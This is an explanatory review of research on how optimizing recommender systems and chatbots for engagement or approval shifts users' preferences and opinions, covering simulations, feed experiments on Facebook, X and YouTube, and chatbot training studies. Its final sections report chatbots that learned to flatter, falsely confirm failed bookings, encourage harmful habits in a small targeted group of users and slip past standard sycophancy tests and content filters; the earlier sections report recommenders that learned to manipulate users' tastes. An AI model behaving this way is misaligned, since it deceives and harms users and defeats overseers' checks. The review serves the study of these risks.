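A hypothetical example shows how this strategy can increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles raise the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing content from 40% to 75%. Each right-wing article has a 10% chance of a click, compared with 40% for a left-wing one, so showing all eight loses an average of 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks. Over the next 15 recommendations, the higher click rate adds an average of 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 clicks. A myopic learner would never show the right-wing articles, because each one lowers the immediate chance of a click.

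The recommender treated right-wing users the same way in reverse. It showed the centrist user, whom the polarization rule did not affect, only content that user already liked. This suggests it showed the others opposing content because of the effect on their later clicks. It also went through the same three phases with types of user that were not in its training.

However, tampering earned the recommender little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a simple policy that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the one that had the best click rate, and the two earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training repeatedly arrived at the manipulative policy even though a much less manipulative one was nearly as good. But the small difference also suggests that a modest penalty, such as a few irritated users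 leaving, might have been enough to remove the advantage of tampering.

### A penalty for departing from natural shifts

One possible remedy is to reward the recommender according to a model of the user's original tastes, so that it gains nothing by changing them. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if a user became interested in politics independently, the system would still treat them as uninterested. A better baseline would allow for the ways people's tastes change without the recommender's influence.

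Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed such a baseline and a way to estimate a recommender's effects before release. They trained a neural network on records of what users were shown and what they chose. The network infers each user's current preferences, and an assumed rule turns these into a predicted choice. Training compares this prediction with the user's actual choice. The network can then simulate, step by step, what users would choose and how their preferences would change under an unreleased recommender.

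To judge whether a change is unwanted, they compare it with the natural shift, which they approximate as the way a user's preferences would develop under random recommendations. Let x_t be the item the user chooses at step t, u_t the user's preferences at that point, and n_t the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. These are all lists of numbers, and the product x_t · u_t measures how much the user values the item. The distance from the natural shift is

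D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · n_t],

where Σ adds up the steps and E averages over the possible choices. D is large when users value what they chose much more than they would have if their tastes had developed without steering. In other words, the system has taught them to like what it shows them.

Carroll and colleagues subtract a penalty based on D from the recommender's reward, plus a second penalty for distance from the user's initial preferences, u₀. With the weights they chose, the recommender in effect maximizes the total of

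x_t · u_t + x_t · u₀ + x_t · n_t.

The system scores well by finding items that appeal to the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become without its influence.

In a simulation of this, users' preferences were directions on a circle. All users started near 130° and became more predictable, and so more engaged, as they approached 80° or 270°, with a stronger effect at 270°. Most users drifted towards 80° under random recommendations, but a long-horizon recommender drove them towards 270°. A myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The table gives the average totals for each recommender, with small rounding differences in the sums.

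| Recommender | Value under current preferences (engagement) | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

On the summed score, the unpenalized long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than the penalized long-horizon one. But the unpenalized long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, 31% above the myopic one's, so a company that looked only at engagement would have chosen it. Its score under natural preferences was negative, which means that users chose items they would on balance have disliked if their tastes had developed without steering. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company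 might not accept.

Carroll and colleagues trained the penalized recommender to maximize this sum, so its high score is unsurprising. In a harder test of whether the method would work without access to the users' true preferences, they trained recommenders only on users simulated by the neural network and then evaluated them on the original users. The penalized version scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. The network's estimates were too favourable to the unpenalized recommenders, but they ranked the recommenders correctly.

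Random recommendations only crudely approximate how users would change without a recommender, because they would still choose what to read. Carroll and colleagues would rather compare users with someone who could see all the available content and choose freely, but no data on such a person exist. Their penalty also applies to good influences, such as when a user learns something from a feed that they would not have learned from random recommendations. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) keeps the comparison with a baseline but permits limited departures from it, both at each step and in total. Other researchers have proposed path-specific objectives, which are meant to stop a system from earning reward by changing the user.

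### How myopic systems change their users

The myopic recommender in that experiment shifted preferences even though it gained nothing from later engagement. A recommender has to show people something, and what it shows can affect them whatever its objective. If it shows what a user is most likely to click now, and exposure makes the user like that content more, the same content becomes a better choice next time. By making the best immediate choice at every step, the recommender steadily changes the user's preferences.

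A recommender can change its users' opinions even without any training. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulated users with opinions along a left–right scale and seven types of political content. One recommender followed a fixed rule of sampling the types for 25 recommendations, then always showing the one with the best click rate. The users' opinions started out spread along the scale and ended up in seven narrow bands. The shift was incidental, because nobody had chosen or trained the rule for its effect on opinions.

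Making a learner myopic removes an incentive to change people but does not prevent it from changing them. Krueger and colleagues draw the same distinction and add that preventing all change would be undesirable, since good arguments and evidence also change people's minds.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes most deployed recommenders as myopic. It also describes the standard method for training language models on human feedback as myopic, if each turn of a conversation counts as one step. Training would need a longer horizon or an outer loop to reward changes in users that pay off in later conversations.

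### The objection that researchers built in the result

The simulated users in these experiments changed because researchers wrote rules that made them change. Krueger and colleagues made exposure increase interest, and Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing content increase partisan clicks. Carroll and colleagues adapted a theory from economics but designed the simulation so that a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive. If real people do not respond this way, the learned strategies would not work on them. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) argues that modelling choices strongly affect the results of recommender system simulations.

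Sparr's thesis shows how much the outcome can depend on what a model assumes about clicks. In his simulation, too, content from the opposing side pushes people towards their own extreme. But the chance of a click depends on how close the content is to the user's opinion, so moderates click on moderate content about as readily as extremists click on extreme content. Users may also leave if too many recommendations fail to interest them. When Sparr trained a recommender just to get clicks and keep users, it shifted opinions only slightly on average and mostly reinforced the two existing clusters of opinion.

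Sparr produced a polarizing recommender by rewarding only clicks on far-left and far-right content. It moved most users to the extremes, but they clicked on 59% of its recommendations, compared with 60% for the ordinary recommender, and slightly more of them quit. Polarization was also possible in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where it could increase clicks, with a strongly partisan user's click rate rising from 40% to as much as 75%. Whether a real system has an incentive to change users' beliefs therefore depends on whether people with certain beliefs use it more or rate it higher, which is the argument's second premise.

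Users may also resist a system's influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, modelled people who know that content influences them and respond by consuming less of it. They proved that such users can limit or prevent unwanted shifts in their opinions while still getting some benefit from the platform. Users can only defend themselves this way if they recognise the influence, which would be difficult if it consisted of small differences in how an assistant words its answers.

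Another approach is to simulate users with a language model, so that researchers don't have to write an explicit rule for how preferences change. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such users browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films. They gradually rated those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. But a language model may simply reproduce descriptions of human behavior in its training data.

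The simulations still show that if users' opinions can change, and the change raises later rewards, standard learning algorithms can find a way to exploit this without anyone programming them to. The recommender built by Kasirzadeh and Evans did so using only counts of recommendations and clicks, with no explicit representation of opinions. Krueger and colleagues showed that a change in the training method can reveal the incentive while the score stays the same. A developer therefore cannot rule out the problem just by checking that beliefs are not part of the reward.

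### Evidence from real users

Records from live systems look less extreme than the simulations. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) analysed the watch histories of TikTok users and found that, over six months, they spent only 22% of their time on their five main clusters of content. TikTok concentrated on a few interests each day, but these interests changed over the months. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used accounts with both neutral and polarizing interests and found that recommendations moved away from climate change and vaccines towards neutral topics.

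Viewing records are an uncertain guide to opinions, though. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) warns that a system's profile of a user's tastes may change even when the tastes themselves have not. A recommender that shows more comedies will record more clicks on comedies even if nobody likes them more than before.

Randomized experiments can separate the effect of recommendations from changes that would have happened anyway. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports that Netflix assigned users to eight groups of about a million each and, for five weeks, recommended more of a particular kind of title to each group. Data like these would suit the method of Carroll and colleagues, which works best with records from many recommenders. A company would also have to ask people what they think in order to study beliefs.

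In another randomized field experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found a feedback loop on a live platform. The platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good, and people who saw it changed their behaviour. The recommender learned from their new behaviour and adjusted their feeds, so engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The campaign, not the recommender, caused the initial change, but the experiment shows that a recommender can help make a change in people's behaviour last.

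*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports the closest test with a conversational system. The researchers trained a chatbot to maximize an estimate of long-term value based on a mixture of user behaviours, then released it to real users. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week rose by 2.60. Users also agreed with the chatbot more often, which was one of the behaviours the training rewarded, according to a comparison of about 4,300 conversations with the old version and 4,200 with the new one.

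Long-horizon training can therefore change how people respond to a chatbot as well as how often they return. But users might agree more because the chatbot has persuaded them, or because it has learned to say things they already accept. Telling these apart would require asking users for their opinions before and after they use the chatbot, without it present. The same researchers found that training on a single objective could produce sycophancy, so the second explanation is plausible.

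A longer horizon also does not guarantee that a model will learn to influence people. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compared training on single replies with training on whole conversations with simulated users. In both cases the model learned to exploit the preference model that scored it, partly through the same habits, such as asking several questions at once. Its scores kept rising while its results on a separate evaluation, MindEval, got worse. Such phrasing tricks raise the score immediately, whereas changing someone's beliefs takes time and may not work, so training is likely to find the tricks first. A belief shift would then have to offer some further gain to be reinforced.

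## Whether engagement-ranked feeds have changed opinions

Social media companies were adjusting their feeds to user reactions years before anyone trained a chatbot that way, so feeds offer the longest record of how this kind of optimization affects people. Most feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger on each one. The evidence on which posts this ranking favours is fairly consistent, but experiments on whether it changes opinions have produced conflicting results.

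### What engagement ranking promotes

A feed may be full of angry posts because the ranking favours anger or because the user chose to follow angry people. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter to separate these two causes. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users in the United States, the first ten tweets in the personalized feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

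Political tweets in the personalized feed expressed more anger than those in the plain one, by 0.75 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average political tweet in the personalized feed would be angrier than about 77% of those in the plain feed. Tweets in the personalized feed were also more partisan and more hostile to one political side or the other, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations. Readers gave these ratings tweet by tweet, so the audit doesn't show whether the feelings lasted.

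For each tweet, the users also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Political tweets chosen by the ranking scored 0.18 standard deviations lower on this question than those in the plain feed, even though Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether rankings bring users back. Users reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

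Ranking by what people say they want has its own bias. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about twenty tweets for each user by the user's stated preferences and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. With so few tweets to choose from, the exercise can't show what a platform could do with its full supply, which might include civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

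Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared the site's two feeds again in the summer of 2023, when Twitter was becoming X. They recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see in each. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. A larger share came from political activists (27% versus 21%) and a smaller share from news organizations (11% versus 27%). The shares of conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%) and liberal posts (33.0% versus 32.0%) were both higher.

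The conservative tilt may not come from optimizing engagement. Gauthier and colleagues say their results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, who by then was Elon Musk. But they cite an earlier study that found a tilt towards right-wing content when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, under different ownership.

### Experiments that found little change

The largest test of how feeds affect opinions was a collaboration between academics and Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the experiments. From late September to late December, the researchers gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed and left a control group on the usual algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms.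 They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content.

The participants' political attitudes, knowledge and offline behaviour did not detectably change. Reason's *Our news feeds ourselves* (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that the findings "rule out even modest effects". The researchers took this as a reason to give feed ranking less weight as a direct cause of polarization. Two related experiments, discussed with Guess in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, did not change political attitudes either. One removed reshared posts, and the other cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months.

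A dispute about timing complicates the Facebook result. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the news feed around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered their control group's feed. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day.

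Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the share under the normal algorithm would have been only about 22% lower than in the chronological feed (0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78). The real correction is probably smaller, because the election came almost halfway through the experiment. This estimate is rough, since the two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

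The dispute is about what people saw, and Bagchi and colleagues did not measure opinions. But the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean algorithmic one, so switching off the ordinary algorithm might have had a different effect. Some Facebook employees have said that the company later withdrew the emergency changes to promote growth. If so, Meta made the kind of choice that worries critics of engagement metrics, though openly enough for its own staff to object.

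Video recommendations have also had little effect in short experiments. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people on a site they built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from real YouTube recommendations. At each step, some participants saw two recommendations that agreed with the previous video and two that opposed it, while others saw three that agreed and one that opposed.

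The one-sided recommendations changed what people chose to watch but barely affected their opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, policy views shifted by 0.03 among conservatives in one experiment and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. Most other effects on policy views were indistinguishable from zero. The fourth experiment played fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that grew steadily more extreme had no more effect than those that stayed at one level.

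The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They defend the short exposure by noting that persuasion experiments published in the same journal over the previous decade had a median exposure of 101 seconds. Many of those experiments showed clear effects. In their own experiments, the starting video also affected moderates' opinions, so the survey questions could detect a change.

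The starting video differed more between groups than the recommendations did. Conservatives with one-sided recommendations chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives with balanced ones, or about half a video per person over four choices. For liberals, the difference was 6 points, or a quarter of a video. An experiment in which people watch nearly the same videos under both systems provides little evidence about a system that changes most of what they see.

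### Experiments that moved feelings and opinions

A more targeted change to the feed did affect how people felt about their opponents. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited X users during the 2024 US election campaign and had them install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes the researchers considered harmful to democracy, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

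The 1,256 people who finished the study spent three days with their ordinary feeds and then seven days in one of two parallel experiments. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants, which cut their exposure by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts from the participant's own political side, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed.

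Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare this with about three years of change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be negligible or about twice the estimate. Anger and sadness also changed while people used the feed, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment.

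About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, even though their feelings had changed. This resembles the argument's fifth premise, in which an assistant influences people without their noticing.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that hostility increases engagement. Removing or adding hostile posts had no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or shares. The share rate did rise from 0.52% to 1.07% in the group that saw more hostility, and most of the other like and share rates also moved in the direction that idea predicts, so a company testing on a million users might have detected an effect. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranking could therefore spread hostility just by favouring political posts. This is somewhat at odds with the Twitter audit,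 in which the ranking also selected the angrier political tweets, but the two studies measured different things in different years.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm instead of a modified feed. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. In July 2023 they randomly assigned users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Because the sample included both groups, the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

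Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved people's political opinions to the right. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, those who switched ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Republicans and independents appeared to account for the change, while Democrats hardly changed their views. Neither party identification nor hostility towards the other party changed significantly.

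Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The effect on the same index was 0.017 standard deviations, still in the conservative direction but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain this, because the group that could switch it off was three times as large as the group that could switch it on.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each experiment changed and what it found.

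| Experiment | Change to the feed | Exposure | Effect on opinions or feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided video recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Small and inconsistent |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards opponents |
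| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and news |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | None detected |

Length of exposure can't explain the pattern by itself, since three months without Facebook's algorithm had no detectable effect and one week with a reordered X feed did. Whether an experiment turned the algorithm on or off explains more. The two that turned it off detected no shift, and the one that turned it on did.

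Gauthier and colleagues trace this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists whose posts it had shown them. In a chronological feed, which contains only posts from followed accounts, the share of posts by conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher for these users than for people who had never switched. Users still follow those accounts after turning the algorithm off, so much of its influence remains in the chronological feed of someone who has used it for years.

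This would also account for the null result on Facebook, where Guess and colleagues' participants had already added friends and followed pages through years of algorithmic suggestions. Experiments in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook also fit the explanation, because leaving cuts off the followed accounts along with the ranking algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarization. Another, during the 2020 election, reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect was not statistically significant at the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

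The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the people who were already using each feed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed on X were older, more educated and more interested in news than those who had stayed with the default. Reweighting the groups to match on the measured characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as how much they wanted to control what they read. Ruling out those differences would require assigning new users their first feed at random and switching some of them later.

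The experiments also measured different things. Party loyalty and general hostility towards the other side are long-standing, while an opinion about a recent criminal investigation may rest on a few weeks of news. This may explain why X's algorithm changed opinions of that kind but not partisanship. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings towards opponents, but they intervened only on the type of post most likely to affect those feelings. Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed showed users less incivility but more political content. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly notes that interventions aimed at animosity have a measurable effect, while those that adjust ideological exposure often do little. The expert also warns against generalizing from the most heated phase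 of an election.

Platforms differ and keep changing, so each result describes one algorithm at one time. Facebook was under emergency rules in 2020, and X had a new owner in 2023. Liu and colleagues used recommendations collected after YouTube had revised its system in response to criticism. Researchers usually can't tell whether a company altered its algorithm during the study.

### Effects that individual randomization misses

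All these experiments assigned individuals to different feeds while everyone else carried on as usual. They can therefore measure how a feed affects the person reading it, but not how engagement ranking affects the whole system in which people write, read and argue. In the main example, given by Milli and colleagues, politicians, journalists and ordinary users may learn to write angrier posts if angry posts reach more readers. Those posts then appear in chronological feeds as well.

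Some notation shows what drops out. Let Y(own, others) be a person's average score on some measure of opinion, where "own" is 1 if that person has a ranked feed and 0 if it is chronological, and "others" is the same for everyone else. Introducing ranking across a whole platform has the total effect

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)].

An experiment that switches a few people to a chronological feed estimates only the effect of a person's own feed. It misses the effect of living among people whose posts and conversations ranking has already shaped, because that effect reaches both groups equally. Suppose a ranked feed makes its own reader 1 point more hostile to the other party, and the change in what people write adds 4 points for everyone. The experiment would estimate an effect of 1 point when the total is 5. The second effect could also be zero or negative,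 and the experiment can't rule that out.

The comparison can also underestimate the effect of ranking. Participants with chronological feeds may talk to friends who have ranked ones, which makes the two groups more alike. Past ranking creates a similar problem because it influenced which accounts participants follow. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their chronological baseline already contains some of the algorithm's influence.

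Researchers could measure more of the total effect by assigning whole communities to one kind of feed, so that people mostly read and talk to others with the same kind. But a study of 40 towns has only 40 units to compare, however many people live in them, and posts spread between towns. Platforms would also have to cooperate. A null result from a study that randomizes individuals is good evidence that changing one person's feed will not change that person's opinions much, but weak evidence that the ranking has had no effect on public opinion.

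### What carries over to an assistant

The feed experiments lend some support to the weak conclusion, that optimizing for user reactions can shift opinions as a by-product, but they do not establish the strong one. When Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's algorithm, engagement rose and users' opinions became more conservative. But the algorithm also showed more entertainment and more popular posts, which could have raised engagement even if opinions had not changed. In the simulated recommenders, users became more valuable to the platform because their opinions had changed, which nobody has shown on a real feed.

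The gap between what people use and what they say they want probably applies to assistants as well. A thumbs-up is closer to the stated preferences that Milli and colleagues collected, while a return visit is closer to the engagement that Twitter optimized. A developer could rely more on explicit ratings to avoid rewarding answers that hold people's attention but they would not endorse. Judging by the re-sorted Twitter feed, this might favour answers that avoid criticising the user's own side.

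Assistants' effects on opinions may also persist, although assistants have no list of followed accounts. Saved memories can preserve the assumptions of earlier conversations, and users may keep reading a news source that an assistant once recommended. Withdrawing a version would not necessarily undo its effects, and a study that took the assistant away from established users could show no effect even if the assistant had changed their opinions when they first began using it.

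Other features of feeds have no close counterpart in assistants. A feed chooses among posts that people have already written, so its output depends on what activists, journalists and entertainers supply. An assistant writes its own answers, and a developer can change their tone on every topic with one update. Its answers also don't compete for an audience the way posts do, so the pressure that may push human authors towards outrage doesn't act on it directly. The hostility that ranking spread on Twitter is therefore poor evidence that training on approval would make an assistant hostile. Agreement and flattery are more likely than hostility when people rate answers addressed to them.

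Feeds and assistants also expose people to content differently. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, most of them written for a general audience. An assistant responds to what a person wants to know and can address their particular doubts, which might make a single conversation more persuasive than a day of scrolling. But many conversations have nothing to do with politics. The effects found on feeds, of two degrees on a feeling thermometer or a tenth of a standard deviation, could be too high or too low as estimates for an assistant, and only experiments with chatbots can show which.

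## Language models trained on simulated user approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment on what an assistant learns from user approval. The researchers took small chatbots with ordinary safety training and retrained them on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. Within a few rounds, the chatbots were flattering users, misleading them and encouraging harmful habits wherever this earned higher ratings.

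The researchers attribute this to gameable feedback, in which the chatbot influences a user to approve of an answer that harms or misleads them. Their experiment shows what training does when some feedback is gameable, but it doesn't measure how much real feedback is.

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

Users normally rate one reply at a time, so companies collect separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Direct preference optimization needs pairs of answers to the same question. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. For a reply y, let

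r = log [π(y)/π₀(y)],

which again compares the model in training with a frozen copy, and let z be the average of r over the replies the model now tends to write. KTO pushes r above z for a reply with a thumbs-up and below z for a reply with a thumbs-down. Each label can be used alone because z provides the comparison that a second answer would otherwise supply.

Training repeats four steps until the ratings stop rising:

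1. The current chatbot holds thousands of new conversations with simulated users.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations by average rating count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest get no label, much as most real replies get none.
4. KTO adjusts the chatbot's weights, and the new version goes into the next round.

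The conversations came from four settings, divided into 28 sub-settings with about 128,000 starting prompts in all.

| Setting | Starting prompts | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | 12,800 | Not hearing about errors | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
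| Action advice | 25,600 | A pleasant experience after doing something risky | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | 12,800 | Answers that matched their ideology | To agree strongly with the user's politics |

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights. Its safety training discouraged most of these behaviours, and KTO could reinforce them only when they appeared by chance in its replies, but the model still learned them. Three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights, also became much more harmful.

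The action-advice setting comes closest to an incentivized shift. A user might ask whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the chatbot replies, another model estimates how likely the user is to try it. Users who go ahead enjoy themselves and tend to rate the next reply higher, so the first answer raises the later score by changing what the user does. Training greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. But an encouraging reply may also please the user immediately, so even a myopic learner could learn to encourage. A control in which the user's choice had no effect on later ratings would be needed to separate the two explanations. The researchers also wrote the pleasant experience into the simulation, which they call unrealistic.

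### Agreement with any political view

The political setting had four kinds of user: liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right. In one starting prompt, the user worries that schools are neglecting handwriting and mental arithmetic in favour of screens, and asks what the chatbot thinks about technology in education. The chatbot's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant, so it had to infer the user's politics from the question. The model that produced the ratings was given the user's ideology and instructions to prefer answers that matched it.

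Agreement was already common before training. It then increased until the chatbot endorsed even the most extreme opinions.

This setting did not reward the chatbot for changing anyone's mind, because each conversation ended after one reply and the simulated user's ideology never changed. The result therefore supports one step of the weak conclusion, that training on approval makes an assistant more agreeable. The other step, that agreement makes people surer of their views, needs evidence from people. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", because the chatbot exploited flaws in how users rate answers and did not alter what users value.

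If agreement does make people more confident in their views, an assistant like this would push liberals and conservatives in opposite directions. The two groups could move apart while the population's average opinion hardly changed, so the effect might not show up in overall survey averages.

A filter for harmful content would also miss most of the uncritical agreement, since it would not flag agreement with a mainstream opinion. Williams and colleagues expected their filter to remove at most a quarter of the political conversations, because only one of the four ideologies led to especially problematic answers.

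### Targeting 2% of users

Few people would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population of users. Gameable users rated the chatbot highly when it supported their habit, while the others wanted it to advise against the habit. Notes in the chatbot's memory described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

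Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It treated gameable users almost as badly as it did when they made up a larger share of users.

The chatbot could also identify gameable users from notes that did not mention gullibility. In one test, half the users were gameable and the notes differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another test, both groups began with identical prompts, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by what they wrote later in the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

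Suppose an encouraging reply gains one point with a gameable user and loses one point with anyone else. Encouragement then raises the expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When 2% of users are gameable, the odds for a random user are 1 to 49, so the chatbot needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The notes in the experiment provided such a clue. Real people rarely state their weaknesses so clearly, but many small clues from a long history of conversations could together be as strong.

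*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' own post about the work, argues that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A model needs enough examples to learn the pattern, and 2% of a million rated conversations is 20,000. The result is therefore more worrying for a widely used assistant than for one with few users.

### What tests and safeguards missed

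Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test measures whether accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The other measures whether feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution becomes kinder when the user claims to like it or to have written it. Scores often stayed the same even when every user in training had been gameable, and with 2% gameable users they were indistinguishable from the original chatbot's.

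The tests contained none of the clues that triggered the harmful behaviour. A developer could add them, for instance by including each user's stored memories in the tests. In the discussion of their post, the researchers agreed that this would be affordable and would probably reveal some of the harm, but not all of it.

Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests might wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

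Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped more, but not reliably. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot still became harmful even though the filter let through only borderline cases. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have extrapolated from small differences in ratings among fairly harmless replies. If so, a slight but consistent preference in the data could lead to behaviour more extreme than any example in it.

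The chatbot's written reasoning gave little warning either. When researchers asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. Training had not used written reasoning. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these justifications are weak evidence for or against harmful intent.

### Whether the result applies to real users

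The rating model's instructions determined what the simulated users liked. For example, they specified that gameable users with a spending problem wanted approval for overspending. The booking chatbot's instructions also stated that users could not see error messages. These choices made the harmful strategies easier to find, and the experiment cannot show how often real people would reward them.

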